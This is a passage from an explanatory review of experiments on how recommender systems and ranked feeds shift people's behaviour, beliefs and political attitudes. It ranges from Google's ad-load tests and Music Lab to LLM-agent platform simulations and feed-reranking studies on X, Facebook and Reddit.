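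Google identified users by browser cookies, and people who never delete their cookies may be unusual. The researchers thought this was unlikely to explain the results, because there is no obvious reason for any bias from cookies to vary with ad quality. Larger changes to the ads also had larger effects. Google was confident enough in the findings to cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, which it says benefited both users and the business.

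These experiments provide good evidence that a system that only displays things can change how people later respond to the same display. The lasting change they measured was in behaviour, and the most natural explanation is a change in belief. Someone who has clicked on several useless ads learns that Google's ads are rarely worth clicking, but may want new shoes just as much as before.

### How long changes take to appear

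Treatment length may help explain why Google found changes that lasted after the treatment ended and Spotify did not. The experts who met with Sigerson and colleagues said that a change to a social media platform's ranking takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. If that effect follows the kind of curve Google found, a two-week test would detect about 28% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

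In an experiment published in 2025, the music service Pandora varied how many ads its listeners heard. The effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Similarly, more diverse recommendations on YouTube's home page increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the increase was still growing after four months.

Effects can also fade or change direction. Notification badges at Pinterest raised daily visits by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. The experts considered such reversals rare. Netflix compared results at two weeks and two months in 200 of its tests, and would have made the same launch decision in 95% of them. Short tests are therefore usually right about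 the direction of an effect but can be badly wrong about its size.

Because these platforms kept the treatment running, an effect that grows over a year could come from changes in people's habits, from a recommender that keeps learning, or from both.

### Habits and self-control

If watching videos is a habit, watching tonight makes watching next week more likely. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested whether social media use is habit-forming in this way by paying people to cut down for a limited time. This is another case of treating people differently and then the same, because everyone faces the same incentives once the payments stop. If use returns to normal straight away, there is little sign of a habit.

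In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tracked about 2,000 American adults' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. People who had been paid to cut down continued to use social media less in the weeks after the payments ended. This suggests that their earlier use was part of the reason they had kept using it.

To study self-control, the researchers also let some participants set limits on their own future screen time, and these people used social media substantially less. A person who expected to use it exactly as much as they wanted would have little reason to set a limit that reduced their use. Other evidence from the study suggests that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

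Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In a policy brief for Brookings (2026), the same economists write that habit formation compounds these problems over time. The 31% figure depends on the model as well as the data, because it requires an assumption about which of a person's conflicting wishes to count, as in the example of the party guest and the potato chips.

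If past use strengthens a preference, as models of addiction assume, the experiment found an induced preference shift, compared with what people would have preferred had they spent less time on social media. But the researchers inferred the stronger preference from how much people used the apps, and they didn't change how anybody's feed was ranked. Messages from friends could sustain a habit of opening Instagram even if its feed were chronological, so the 31% isn't an estimate of recommenders' effect.

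### A changed recommender instead of a changed person

An experiment on a short-video platform shows how a recommender can make it look as if its users have changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest, but only for a randomly chosen group of users.

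The campaign backfired. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost. The researchers tracked users for about two months in total.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign changed the recommender rather than giving people a new habit of watching late at night. In their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some users already enjoyed videos about celebrities. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign put celebrities in their feeds, the users responded, and the recommender learned to show them more of the same.

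This complicates the treat-then-equalize design, because two groups given the same software can still get different feeds if the software has different data about them. On X, the accounts people had followed carried the effects of ranking into their chronological feeds. Here, the recommender's records seem to have carried over effects in a similar way. The experiment on digital addiction may have the same problem, since somebody who spends less time on Instagram also gives it less data and may return to a less appealing feed.

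Luo and colleagues support their explanation by showing that the kinds of videos people received changed, and that users who had previously seen many celebrity videos differed from users who had seen few. This evidence fits their account, but some people may also have gotten used to staying up. A stronger test would be to retrain the recommender for half of the treated users without any data from the campaign week. If those users still watched more than people who never had the campaign, at least part of the change would be in the users.

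### What people expect to like

The experiments described so far all measured what people did and inferred what they thought. On the film site MovieLens, researchers also asked people what they thought of films they hadn't seen. MovieLens predicts how its users will rate films but doesn't show the films or sell anything, so it has no commercial reason to promote one film over another.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed 1,006 users over six months in 2021. For each person, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them, in order of rating, into groups of three. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to a set that could appear in surveys, and one to a set that could appear in both surveys and recommendations. The three sets therefore suited that person about equally well.

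The surveys showed a film's title and poster without the predicted rating. Users said how they expected to rate the film and how sure they were. This made them think about the film without telling them that the site recommended it. The results below cover the groups of three from which the site displayed at least one film:

| Set | What the user could see on the site | Share of films watched |
|---|---|---|
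| Control | Nothing from the experiment | 1.2% |
| Survey only | The film in a survey | 1.4% |
| Recommended | The film in a survey and among eight "top picks" | 3.2% |

Just bringing a film to someone's attention had a small effect on whether they watched it, 0.2 percentage points, or 1.1 using a looser measure of what people had watched. Recommending the film had a much larger effect, and also raised the chance that people opened its details page by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%.

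Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations work by changing what people believe about a film. People were more likely to watch films they expected to rate highly and felt sure about. But on average, recommending a film had no detectable effect on how sure people were or on how closely their expected rating matched the site's prediction. Only people who had been unsure showed an effect. Among the least sure, uncertainty fell by about 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expected rating moved about 0.055 points closer to the site's prediction on a five-point scale.

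These shifts seem too small to explain the extra viewing. In the same data, an expected rating one point higher goes with about 1 percentage point more viewing, and going from completely unsure to completely sure goes with about 3. Even if every expected rating moved upwards, the shifts among the least sure users would add only

0.055 × 1 + 0.017 × 3 ≈ 0.1 percentage points

while recommendations added between 1.2 and 1.8 points in the comparisons that focused on films the site had displayed. The researchers note that their test understates the change in beliefs, because anybody who was convinced enough to watch the film dropped out of the comparison. This could account for a good part of the gap. Recommendations may also work partly as reminders when someone is deciding what to watch that evening. In a revised version of the paper, Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues (2024), in *The Informational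 Role of Online Recommendations*, still conclude that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced viewers.

### How little research measures taste

The MovieLens experiment comes closer than the others to measuring people's mental states, but it measured belief rather than taste. It assumes that how much a person would enjoy a film is fixed, and measures how well they can predict it. It wasn't designed to detect whether six months of recommendations had made somebody fonder of westerns.

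Very few experiments seem to measure taste directly, and none in this section does. Platforms have little need to measure it, because they can use visits and watch time to decide whether to launch a feature. Outside researchers can ask people what they like, but they usually can't control a commercial feed for long enough to change those tastes.

The necessary experiment would randomly assign new users of a music app to different recommenders for a year. Everyone would then listen to and rate the same unfamiliar songs, and choose from the same menu without a recommender. The app would have to hide its predicted ratings, since seeing them can influence the ratings people give. If the groups still differed after several months with the same feed, that would show a lasting change in taste.

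## Does information move people when nothing is being optimized?

When a feed changes people, the cause may be its ranking objective, or any feed that kept them reading might have had the same effect. Most of the experiments described so far compared one feed with another. To find out how much of the effect depends on the objective, we also need to know how a display affects people when nobody has tuned it to maximize anything.

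### Splitting the effect in two

Take some outcome Y, such as how many questions out of ten a person gets right in a news quiz. Y(none) is the person's score with no feed, Y(plain) the score with a feed that nobody optimized, such as a chronological one, and Y(ranked) the score with a feed ranked for engagement. Then

Y(ranked) − Y(none) = [Y(plain) − Y(none)] + [Y(ranked) − Y(plain)]

The left-hand side is the total effect of having a ranked feed. The first bracket is the channel part, which is the effect of having a feed at all. The second bracket is the objective part, which is the effect of ranking the feed for engagement. The equation is always true because Y(plain) cancels out.

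Suppose a person would score 5 with no feed, 7 with a chronological feed and 6 with a ranked one. The channel part is +2, the objective part is −1 and the whole effect is +1. The whole effect can therefore be small even when both parts are large, if they have opposite signs.

As with induced preference shifts, the answer depends on the alternative we choose. If the same person would score 5.5 with a random feed, and we use that as the plain feed, both parts become +0.5. People who post in a plain feed may still badly want to persuade somebody, but no system selects posts for their effect on the reader.

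| Comparison | What it estimates | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed and no feed | The whole effect | Studies that paid people to deactivate their accounts |
| Ranked feed and chronological feed | The objective part | Twitter's holdout and the feed-switching experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X |
| Plain feed and no feed | The channel part | Apparently none on a large platform |

We can't fill the gap in the last row by taking the whole effect from one experiment and subtracting the objective part found in another, because the equation only holds if all three terms describe the same people, on the same platform, at the same time. In the experiment on X, for example, Gauthier and colleagues estimated the effect of ranking on political attitudes at 0.12 standard deviations for people who had started on the chronological feed and −0.02 for those who had started on the ranked one.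 If a separate study had found a whole effect of 0.10, the channel part would be −0.02 using the first estimate and 0.12 using the second. We could then conclude either that having a feed does almost nothing or that it accounts for the entire effect.

The difficulty is that someone who leaves Facebook after ten years is still influenced by having used it, unlike someone who never joined. People who agree to give up an account for money may also differ from people who only agree to try another feed.

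### Music Lab

Smaller experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers build the whole display themselves. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, visited an online "music market" where they could play, rate and download any of 48 songs by unknown bands.

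The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in the worlds could also see how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets them all. They measured a song's unpredictability as the average gap between its shares of downloads in each pair of worlds. If a song got 2% of the downloads in one world, 6% in another and 10% in a third, the gaps would be 4, 4 and 8 percentage points, for an average of 5.3.

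In the first experiment, every participant saw the songs in a random order, so the worlds differed from the independent group only by the download count next to each song. Downloads were still spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Songs' shares of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. A second experiment sorted the songs by downloads in the eight worlds, and both effects grew.

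The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly in any world, and those it liked least rarely did well. Almost any result was possible for the rest. The results were similar in a later run with 2,930 participants, whose backgrounds and preferences differed considerably from those of the original participants.

Nobody chose which songs would become hits. A few early downloads, partly a matter of luck, influenced the next visitors, whose downloads influenced later visitors. The first experiment is the better evidence here because it did not rank the songs. Sorting by popularity is a fixed rule that nobody tuned, but it is a step towards ranking by engagement.

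Salganik and colleagues showed that adding one accurate piece of information to a display can change what people choose, even when the system has no aim. They compared two plain displays, so their result isn't the channel part as defined above. It also concerns behaviour rather than taste, since each person took part only once and somebody who sees that a song is popular may reasonably infer that it is worth a try.

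Running eight worlds also showed that the same songs and the same kind of audience could produce different sets of hits. A single world with the counts hidden from half of its visitors would have shown only how the counts affected individual choices.

Salganik and Watts (2008) later tested false information in *Leading the herd astray*. They inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then moved towards their false popularity, although the very best eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that they noticed, at least indirectly, that the list had become a worse guide.

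### Displayed ratings and search results

A single number can also influence what people say about something they already know. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked MovieLens users to re-rate films while showing them predicted ratings, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered. The new ratings shifted toward the altered predictions. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, found a similar effect when people rated television programmes and jokes immediately after seeing them.

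Psychologists call this anchoring. It's hard to tell from a rating whether the person enjoyed the joke more or only used the scale differently. Someone hesitating between three stars and four may choose four because that number is on the screen. Even then, the effect matters for a recommender because it trains on ratings that its own display has distorted.

Other experiments change only the order of information. In *The search engine manipulation effect*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) had undecided voters research candidates with a mock search engine. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but the top results favoured one candidate for some voters and the opponent for others. Voters' preferences shifted towards the favoured candidate, and many didn't notice the bias. The same researchers have replicated the effect and found that warning people about the bias reduces it.

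These experiments probably overstate what a real search engine could do to an election. In most of them, Americans judged unfamiliar candidates in an Australian election. The last one recruited undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election, and the order still shifted their preferences even though they were already familiar with the candidates. But in every experiment, people gave their preferences straight after using a single search engine. A later experiment also raises doubts about the mechanism. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people balanced sets of results on debated topics and varied only how strongly the order favoured one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. Their exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the pages they opened, so order may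 matter mainly because it affects what people read.

The person who sets a biased order in such an experiment has an aim, as a propagandist would, but the software doesn't adapt to the reader or learn from clicks. Preferences shift anyway, as long as readers start at the top of the list.

### How far could a platform move people?

These experiments each test one display. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a more general measure of a company's ability to change people through its algorithm. For each user u, let z(u) be the user's current data, such as minutes spent on political videos, and let z_f(u) be what the data would be if the company took action f, such as adopting a different ranking. Performative power is

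P = sup over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where n is the number of users, dist is a measure of distance and E averages over chance. In words, it is the average change across users under the available action that would change them most. (The "sup" covers cases where no single action is the largest.)

Suppose one viewer watches 60 minutes of political videos a week and another watches 20. If a different ranking would change these figures to 45 and 35, each viewer's time changes by 15 minutes and P is at least 15. P counts both changes, even though the average viewing time stays at 40 minutes.

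P doesn't depend on the company's objective, so, as Hardt and colleagues point out, an investigator can measure it without knowing what that objective is or whether the company achieves it. P describes what the channel could do, whoever controlled it. P also limits the objective part of the decomposition. If switching to a plain feed is one of the company's available actions, the average difference between the ranked feed and the plain one can't exceed P for the same outcome.

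A company that tries to predict its users can learn what they already do, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. Hardt and colleagues prove that the gain from steering is small if the company's performative power is low. In a simple theoretical market, they find that a monopoly has the most performative power, that personalization increases it, and that two companies offering perfect substitutes can have none. The control claim therefore has a rough economic interpretation, which is that people are harder to steer when they can easily switch to a competitor.

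Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower bound on this power in online search. They personally recruited 85 people to install a browser extension for Google and Bing. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results page alone or rearranged it, for example by swapping the first two results. Over five months, the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

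With Google's usual order, people clicked on the top result 43% of the time. When the extension moved that result to second place, the rate fell by 19 percentage points to 24%, a loss of about 44% of its clicks. Moving it to third place instead lowered the rate by 27 points. The result displayed first got the most clicks on average in every arrangement, but Google's original top result got more clicks there than the other results did. People therefore responded to both relevance and position.

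The study's example is an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service over rivals. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Google had pushed its rivals down the page and displayed its own service in an eye-catching box. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that, on searches where such a box normally appeared, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when they moved it down one place and also added ads and the box.

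The participants were mostly people the researchers could reach personally, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. Changing what someone clicks is also a much smaller effect than changing their political opinion. Users will tolerate only limited changes, too. The Commission had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week because larger changes made the results noticeably worse.

Position effects of this kind depend partly on optimization, even though the results were reordered at random. People click on Google's first result partly because years of using a carefully tuned search engine have taught them that it is usually good. Position would probably have a smaller effect in a list that people knew was in random order. So part of the effect we attribute to the channel itself may come from trust that people developed by using optimized results.

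*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this research, adds that a position effect is a lower bound on performative power only if there is no interference between users. That assumption seems reasonable for private searches but not for a market like Music Lab's.

### Leaving Facebook

Studies that pay people to deactivate their accounts estimate the whole effect of using a platform. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) did this with American Facebook users in the weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The people who left knew less about the news than those who stayed, were less politically polarized and reported slightly higher well-being. They also used Facebook less after the payments ended.

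A larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election had a different result on polarization. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found that leaving either platform had almost no effect on affective or issue polarization. Secondary analyses again suggested that people who left Facebook knew less about general news. The 2020 experiment gives less support than the 2018 one to the idea that years on a platform leave political effects which switching the ranking off can't undo.

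The 2020 study and the chronological-feed experiment at Meta belong to the same project and cover the same platforms and election, so they are the best pair for estimating the channel part by subtracting the objective part from the whole effect. If the whole effect on polarization and the objective part were both close to zero, the channel part was probably also close to zero over those few weeks. However, the two experiments had different participants, all of whom had used ranked feeds before.

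Leaving Facebook seems to have reduced people's knowledge of the news, at least in 2018, while replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political knowledge. We would expect this if people pick up news from a feed in whatever order it comes. Using Facebook therefore seems to affect what people believe, but the ranking objective doesn't appear to be the main cause.

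However, people who deactivate lose their groups and event invitations as well as their feed, and they fill the free time with something else. Some of the difference could come from these other changes.

### A simulated platform without engagement ranking

Companies are unlikely to rebuild their platforms without ranking for an experiment, so some researchers simulate a platform that has none. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 artificial users and used the language model GPT-4o-mini to generate their actions. They based each user's description on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large political survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users could share news with a comment, repost what they saw and follow users whose posts had been reposted.

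The users soon formed partisan clusters. The researchers measured this with an index that compares the number of links between the parties, EL, with the number within them, IL:

E–I = (EL − IL) ÷ (EL + IL)

The average was −0.84, which means only 8% of links crossed party lines. The top 10% of users had about 75–80% of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers than others.

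Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization. That description doesn't quite fit their basic model. Half of each ten-post timeline came from strangers, and the software favoured strangers' posts that had many reposts. A better test of their conclusion is a version in which strangers' posts appeared newest first:

| | Favouring popular posts | Newest first |
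|---|---|---|
| Partisan clustering | Strong | No weaker |
| Inequality of followers (Gini) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |
| Link between partisanship and influence | Weak | Stronger |

Most of the extreme inequality seems to come from the objective part of the decomposition, because favouring popular posts makes them even more popular. The clustering doesn't come from that part, since it appeared with both kinds of timeline.

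But the clustering may have come from the descriptions of the users. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this with the same simulation framework. The original descriptions included lines like "You are a strong Democrat" and listed people and groups that the user loved or hated. Before the simulated users had interacted with anyone, the gap in their warmth towards the two parties was already 15 points larger, on a 100-point scale, than in the survey answers they were based on. Every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans described Democrats in similar terms.

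Michailidis and colleagues then left the platform unchanged and deleted the lists of loves and hates, the party labels and finally the past votes from the users' descriptions. The descriptions still included each user's ideology and the issues they cared about. With the full descriptions, almost no links crossed party lines. As the researchers removed the partisan statements, the share of cross-party links rose towards the 21.5% that an earlier study found among American legislators on Twitter. Deleting the same statements only from the profiles that other users could see made little difference.

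No version matched all the real-world figures, so the milder descriptions aren't necessarily right. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) also notes that simulated users may vary less than people do, and that results can change when researchers repeat a test.

The result on inequality is somewhat more reliable, because Larooij and Törnberg changed the timeline but kept the same kind of users. The clustering is much weaker evidence about platforms. A model whose prompt describes it as hating the other party will seldom follow that party's members, and Michailidis and colleagues got consistent results whether the timeline was chronological or deliberately included posts from the other side.

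## Does the effect depend on what the ranking is optimized for?

Music Lab's download counts changed what people chose, even though they weren't optimized for any goal. Researchers can measure what a ranking objective adds by keeping the platform and users the same and changing only the rule that orders the posts. Several teams have done this without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that reorder a feed before it appears on the screen.

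### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues examined what Twitter's usual ranking puts at the top. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the ranked timeline would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order.

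The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more sadness (0.22) and anxiety (0.23). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants reported that the ranked political tweets made them feel worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, in case participants had misjudged them, and got similar results.

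People reported more of all four emotions, including happiness, when reading the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms keep the ranking that brings users back.

These are immediate reactions to single tweets, so they don't show that anyone's view of the other party had changed a week later. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization after seven weeks of X's ranked feed.

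The survey also asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had selected. Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the collected tweets that the person had valued most. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's own politics. A platform that ranked by what people say they want might therefore produce a calmer but more one-sided feed.

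Nobody used the third timeline, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to build it from. It is evidence of what such a rule would select, but not of how the selection would affect people.

### Does hostility hold people's attention?

If hostile posts keep people on a platform, a ranker trained on engagement will tend to favour them even if nobody at the company wants that. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks to test whether such posts keep people there (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2022). A ProMarket article by one of the researchers, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile, and reports 742 participants. In a 2023 draft, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reported that their software classified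 as toxic 6.6% of the content people saw.

People whose extension hid these posts spent less time on the three platforms, looked at less content and saw fewer advertisements. They moved some of their use to platforms that the extension didn't cover. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found that toxic content makes people curious, which may be why they stay even if they dislike it.

The participants' own posts also became less toxic. On a real platform, this change in behaviour would spread, because one person's posts appear in other people's feeds.

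Kalra (2024) tested a feed with no ranking objective in an experiment with 5 million users of a TikTok-like video platform in India. Showing people random posts instead of ranked ones cut their exposure to toxic content about minorities by 27%, but also cut overall use of the platform by 35%. If the 27% is a drop in the number of toxic posts people saw, rather than in their share of the feed, the drop in use would be enough to explain it.

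### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would change its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations between friends and family, over passive viewing. It did this by giving comments and reshares much more weight than likes in the ranking formula.

According to internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen and described by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, some of Facebook's own researchers concluded that the ranking change rewarded outrage, because posts that make people angry get a lot of comments. European political parties reportedly told Facebook that they had begun publishing more negative posts because those now reached more people.

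This is weaker evidence than an experiment because Facebook changed the feed for everybody, politics was getting angrier for other reasons, and the documents mostly record what employees and parties believed. But the episode illustrates why a company can't simply pick a good objective. Facebook said it wanted meaningful conversation, but its software counted comments, and arguments between strangers also produce many comments.

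An extension installed by a few thousand people can't reproduce the parties' reaction, because authors write for the feed that most of their readers see.

### Moving hostile posts down or up

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) started with X's ranked feed and changed only the amount of hostile political content. *Science* published the study in November 2025. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. The researchers excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened.

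A language model scored every political post on eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the average feed.

For the first three days, the extension changed nothing while the researchers recorded a baseline. For the next seven, it altered the feeds of treated participants in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and treated participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts to the feed, and treated participants saw 23% more.

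The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives these results:

- Fewer hostile posts: 2.11 degrees warmer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06)
- More hostile posts: 2.48 degrees colder (95% interval 0.17 to 4.79)

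The abstract of the published version gives a shift of two points for both and reports no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Each interval nearly reaches zero, so the true effect of either treatment could be a small fraction of a degree. The two results are more convincing together because the effects were in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The effects differ by about 4.6 degrees, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 7.6 if we treat the experiments as independent.

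Participants are also unlikely to have told the researchers what they wanted to hear. About three quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their time on X, and the others guessed changes it hadn't made.

In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. Sadness moved the same way, by about 4 points. There was no significant change in emotions in the survey after the experiment, so these reactions were probably brief. The researchers did not follow people long enough to learn whether the change in warmth was brief too.

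Unlike Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. The experiment was short and may have missed a small effect. The two teams also looked for different kinds of posts, since a post can be rude without being partisan, and someone can politely propose ignoring an election result.

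### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, cited earlier for its small overall effect on polarization, compared several ranking algorithms directly. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to submit algorithms, had a panel of experts judge them, chose three, and added two of their own. The experiment ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, and each participant was assigned to one of the five algorithms or to a control group.

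The team's two rankers used a weighted sum like X's, but with different inputs. One added up how far a post showed reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, common ground and personal experience, with equal weights. The other also subtracted an average of undesirable qualities, such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. Suppose a passionate post scores 0.6 on all the good qualities and 0.4 on all the bad ones, while a milder post scores 0.5 and 0.1. The first ranker puts the passionate post on top, by 0.6 to 0.5. Subtracting the bad qualities leaves the passionate post with 0.2 and the milder one with 0.4, so the second ranker reverses the order.

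The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the platforms' usual ranking. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes a day, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts by their good qualities | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
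| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reordered posts by good qualities minus bad ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties' voters should find valuable | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
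| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

All five estimates for polarization are negative. The pooled estimate is −0.027, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to just below zero. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, but this estimate alone is significant only at the 10% level.

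The rankers had no detectable effect on most of the other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence and estimates of how much the other side supports it. They also didn't improve knowledge of the news, even when the ranker added news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. They answered questions about whether they had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively by something, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Challenging Stereotypes and Add News account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that these rankers may have removed posts people valued. The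 last explanation doesn't fit Add News very well, because Add News deleted nothing. Diverse Approval also replaced posts, but without a comparable decline.

Overall, the researchers report that participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. These pooled figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone, and a simple average of the five separate results for X is only 0.13, so the results for individual rankers are safer to use. The ranker that penalized toxic posts added about half a minute a day on X, where participants averaged only about three minutes a day on their computers. X's own ranking apparently didn't maximize these people's time on the site. On Facebook, where the same ranker reduced time spent, engagement and civility seem to conflict more.

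The rankers' estimated effects on polarization range from −0.011 to −0.044, but each estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so chance could explain the differences between them. Reordering by good qualities alone had no significant effect. Reordering that also penalized bad qualities did, but the two rankers' effects were not significantly different from each other. The experiment provides some evidence that several ranking rules reduce polarization compared with the usual ranking, but very little evidence about which rule reduces it most.

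The result may also depend on X. Among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before treatment, the pooled effect on polarization was −0.015 and not significant. This doesn't establish an effect on Facebook or Reddit, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out one as large as in the full sample.

### Reordering and adding posts

Three of these five rankers added posts that the platform had not selected, so they changed which posts were available as well as how they were ordered. If Add News reduced polarization, the reason may be that people read more news from reliable outlets, and 15% more news chosen at random from the same outlets might have worked equally well. The experiment had no group that received random additions, so it can't separate the effect of adding news from the effect of how the news was chosen.

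Stray and colleagues compare Add News with an earlier experiment by the economist Ro'ee Levy, which asked people on social media to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics but didn't change the ranking rule. Polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations in Levy's experiment, similar to the 0.044 for Add News.

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment has a similar complication. X wouldn't give them extra hostile posts, so they took some from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the reader's politics. The average participant saw 158 posts a day, perhaps 17 of them hostile. Moving hostile posts down therefore removed about 15 a day, while the other treatment added about 4, yet the two effects were about the same size. Both estimates are imprecise, so this could be chance, but each borrowed post may also have had a stronger effect than the ones X had already chosen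 for the same reader.

The best tests of a ranking criterion are therefore the three treatments that only reordered a person's own feed: Piccardi and colleagues' treatment with fewer hostile posts and the two bridging rankers. Two of the three had significant effects, and both of those pushed hostile or toxic posts down.

Reordering posts can come close to removing them, though. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern University's news site that the team "didn't remove anything", because they were worried about seeming to censor people. But hardly anyone scrolled far enough to see the hostile posts that remained in the feed.

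### The objective or the channel?

The experiments support parts of two views. Critics of social media often blame engagement ranking, which implies that a platform could fix the problem by optimizing for something else. Others think a stream of posts will influence people however it is ranked.

The ranking criterion largely determines the direction of the effect. On the same platform in the same summer, people felt warmer towards the other party when hostile posts moved down the feed and colder when a ranker added more of them. The presence of a feed alone would not easily explain this difference, since both groups had one.

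The ranking criterion also explains some of the effect's size. Meta's experiments replaced engagement ranking with chronological order, which changed many things about the feed at once. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to affect how people feel about the other party and removed nearly all of them.

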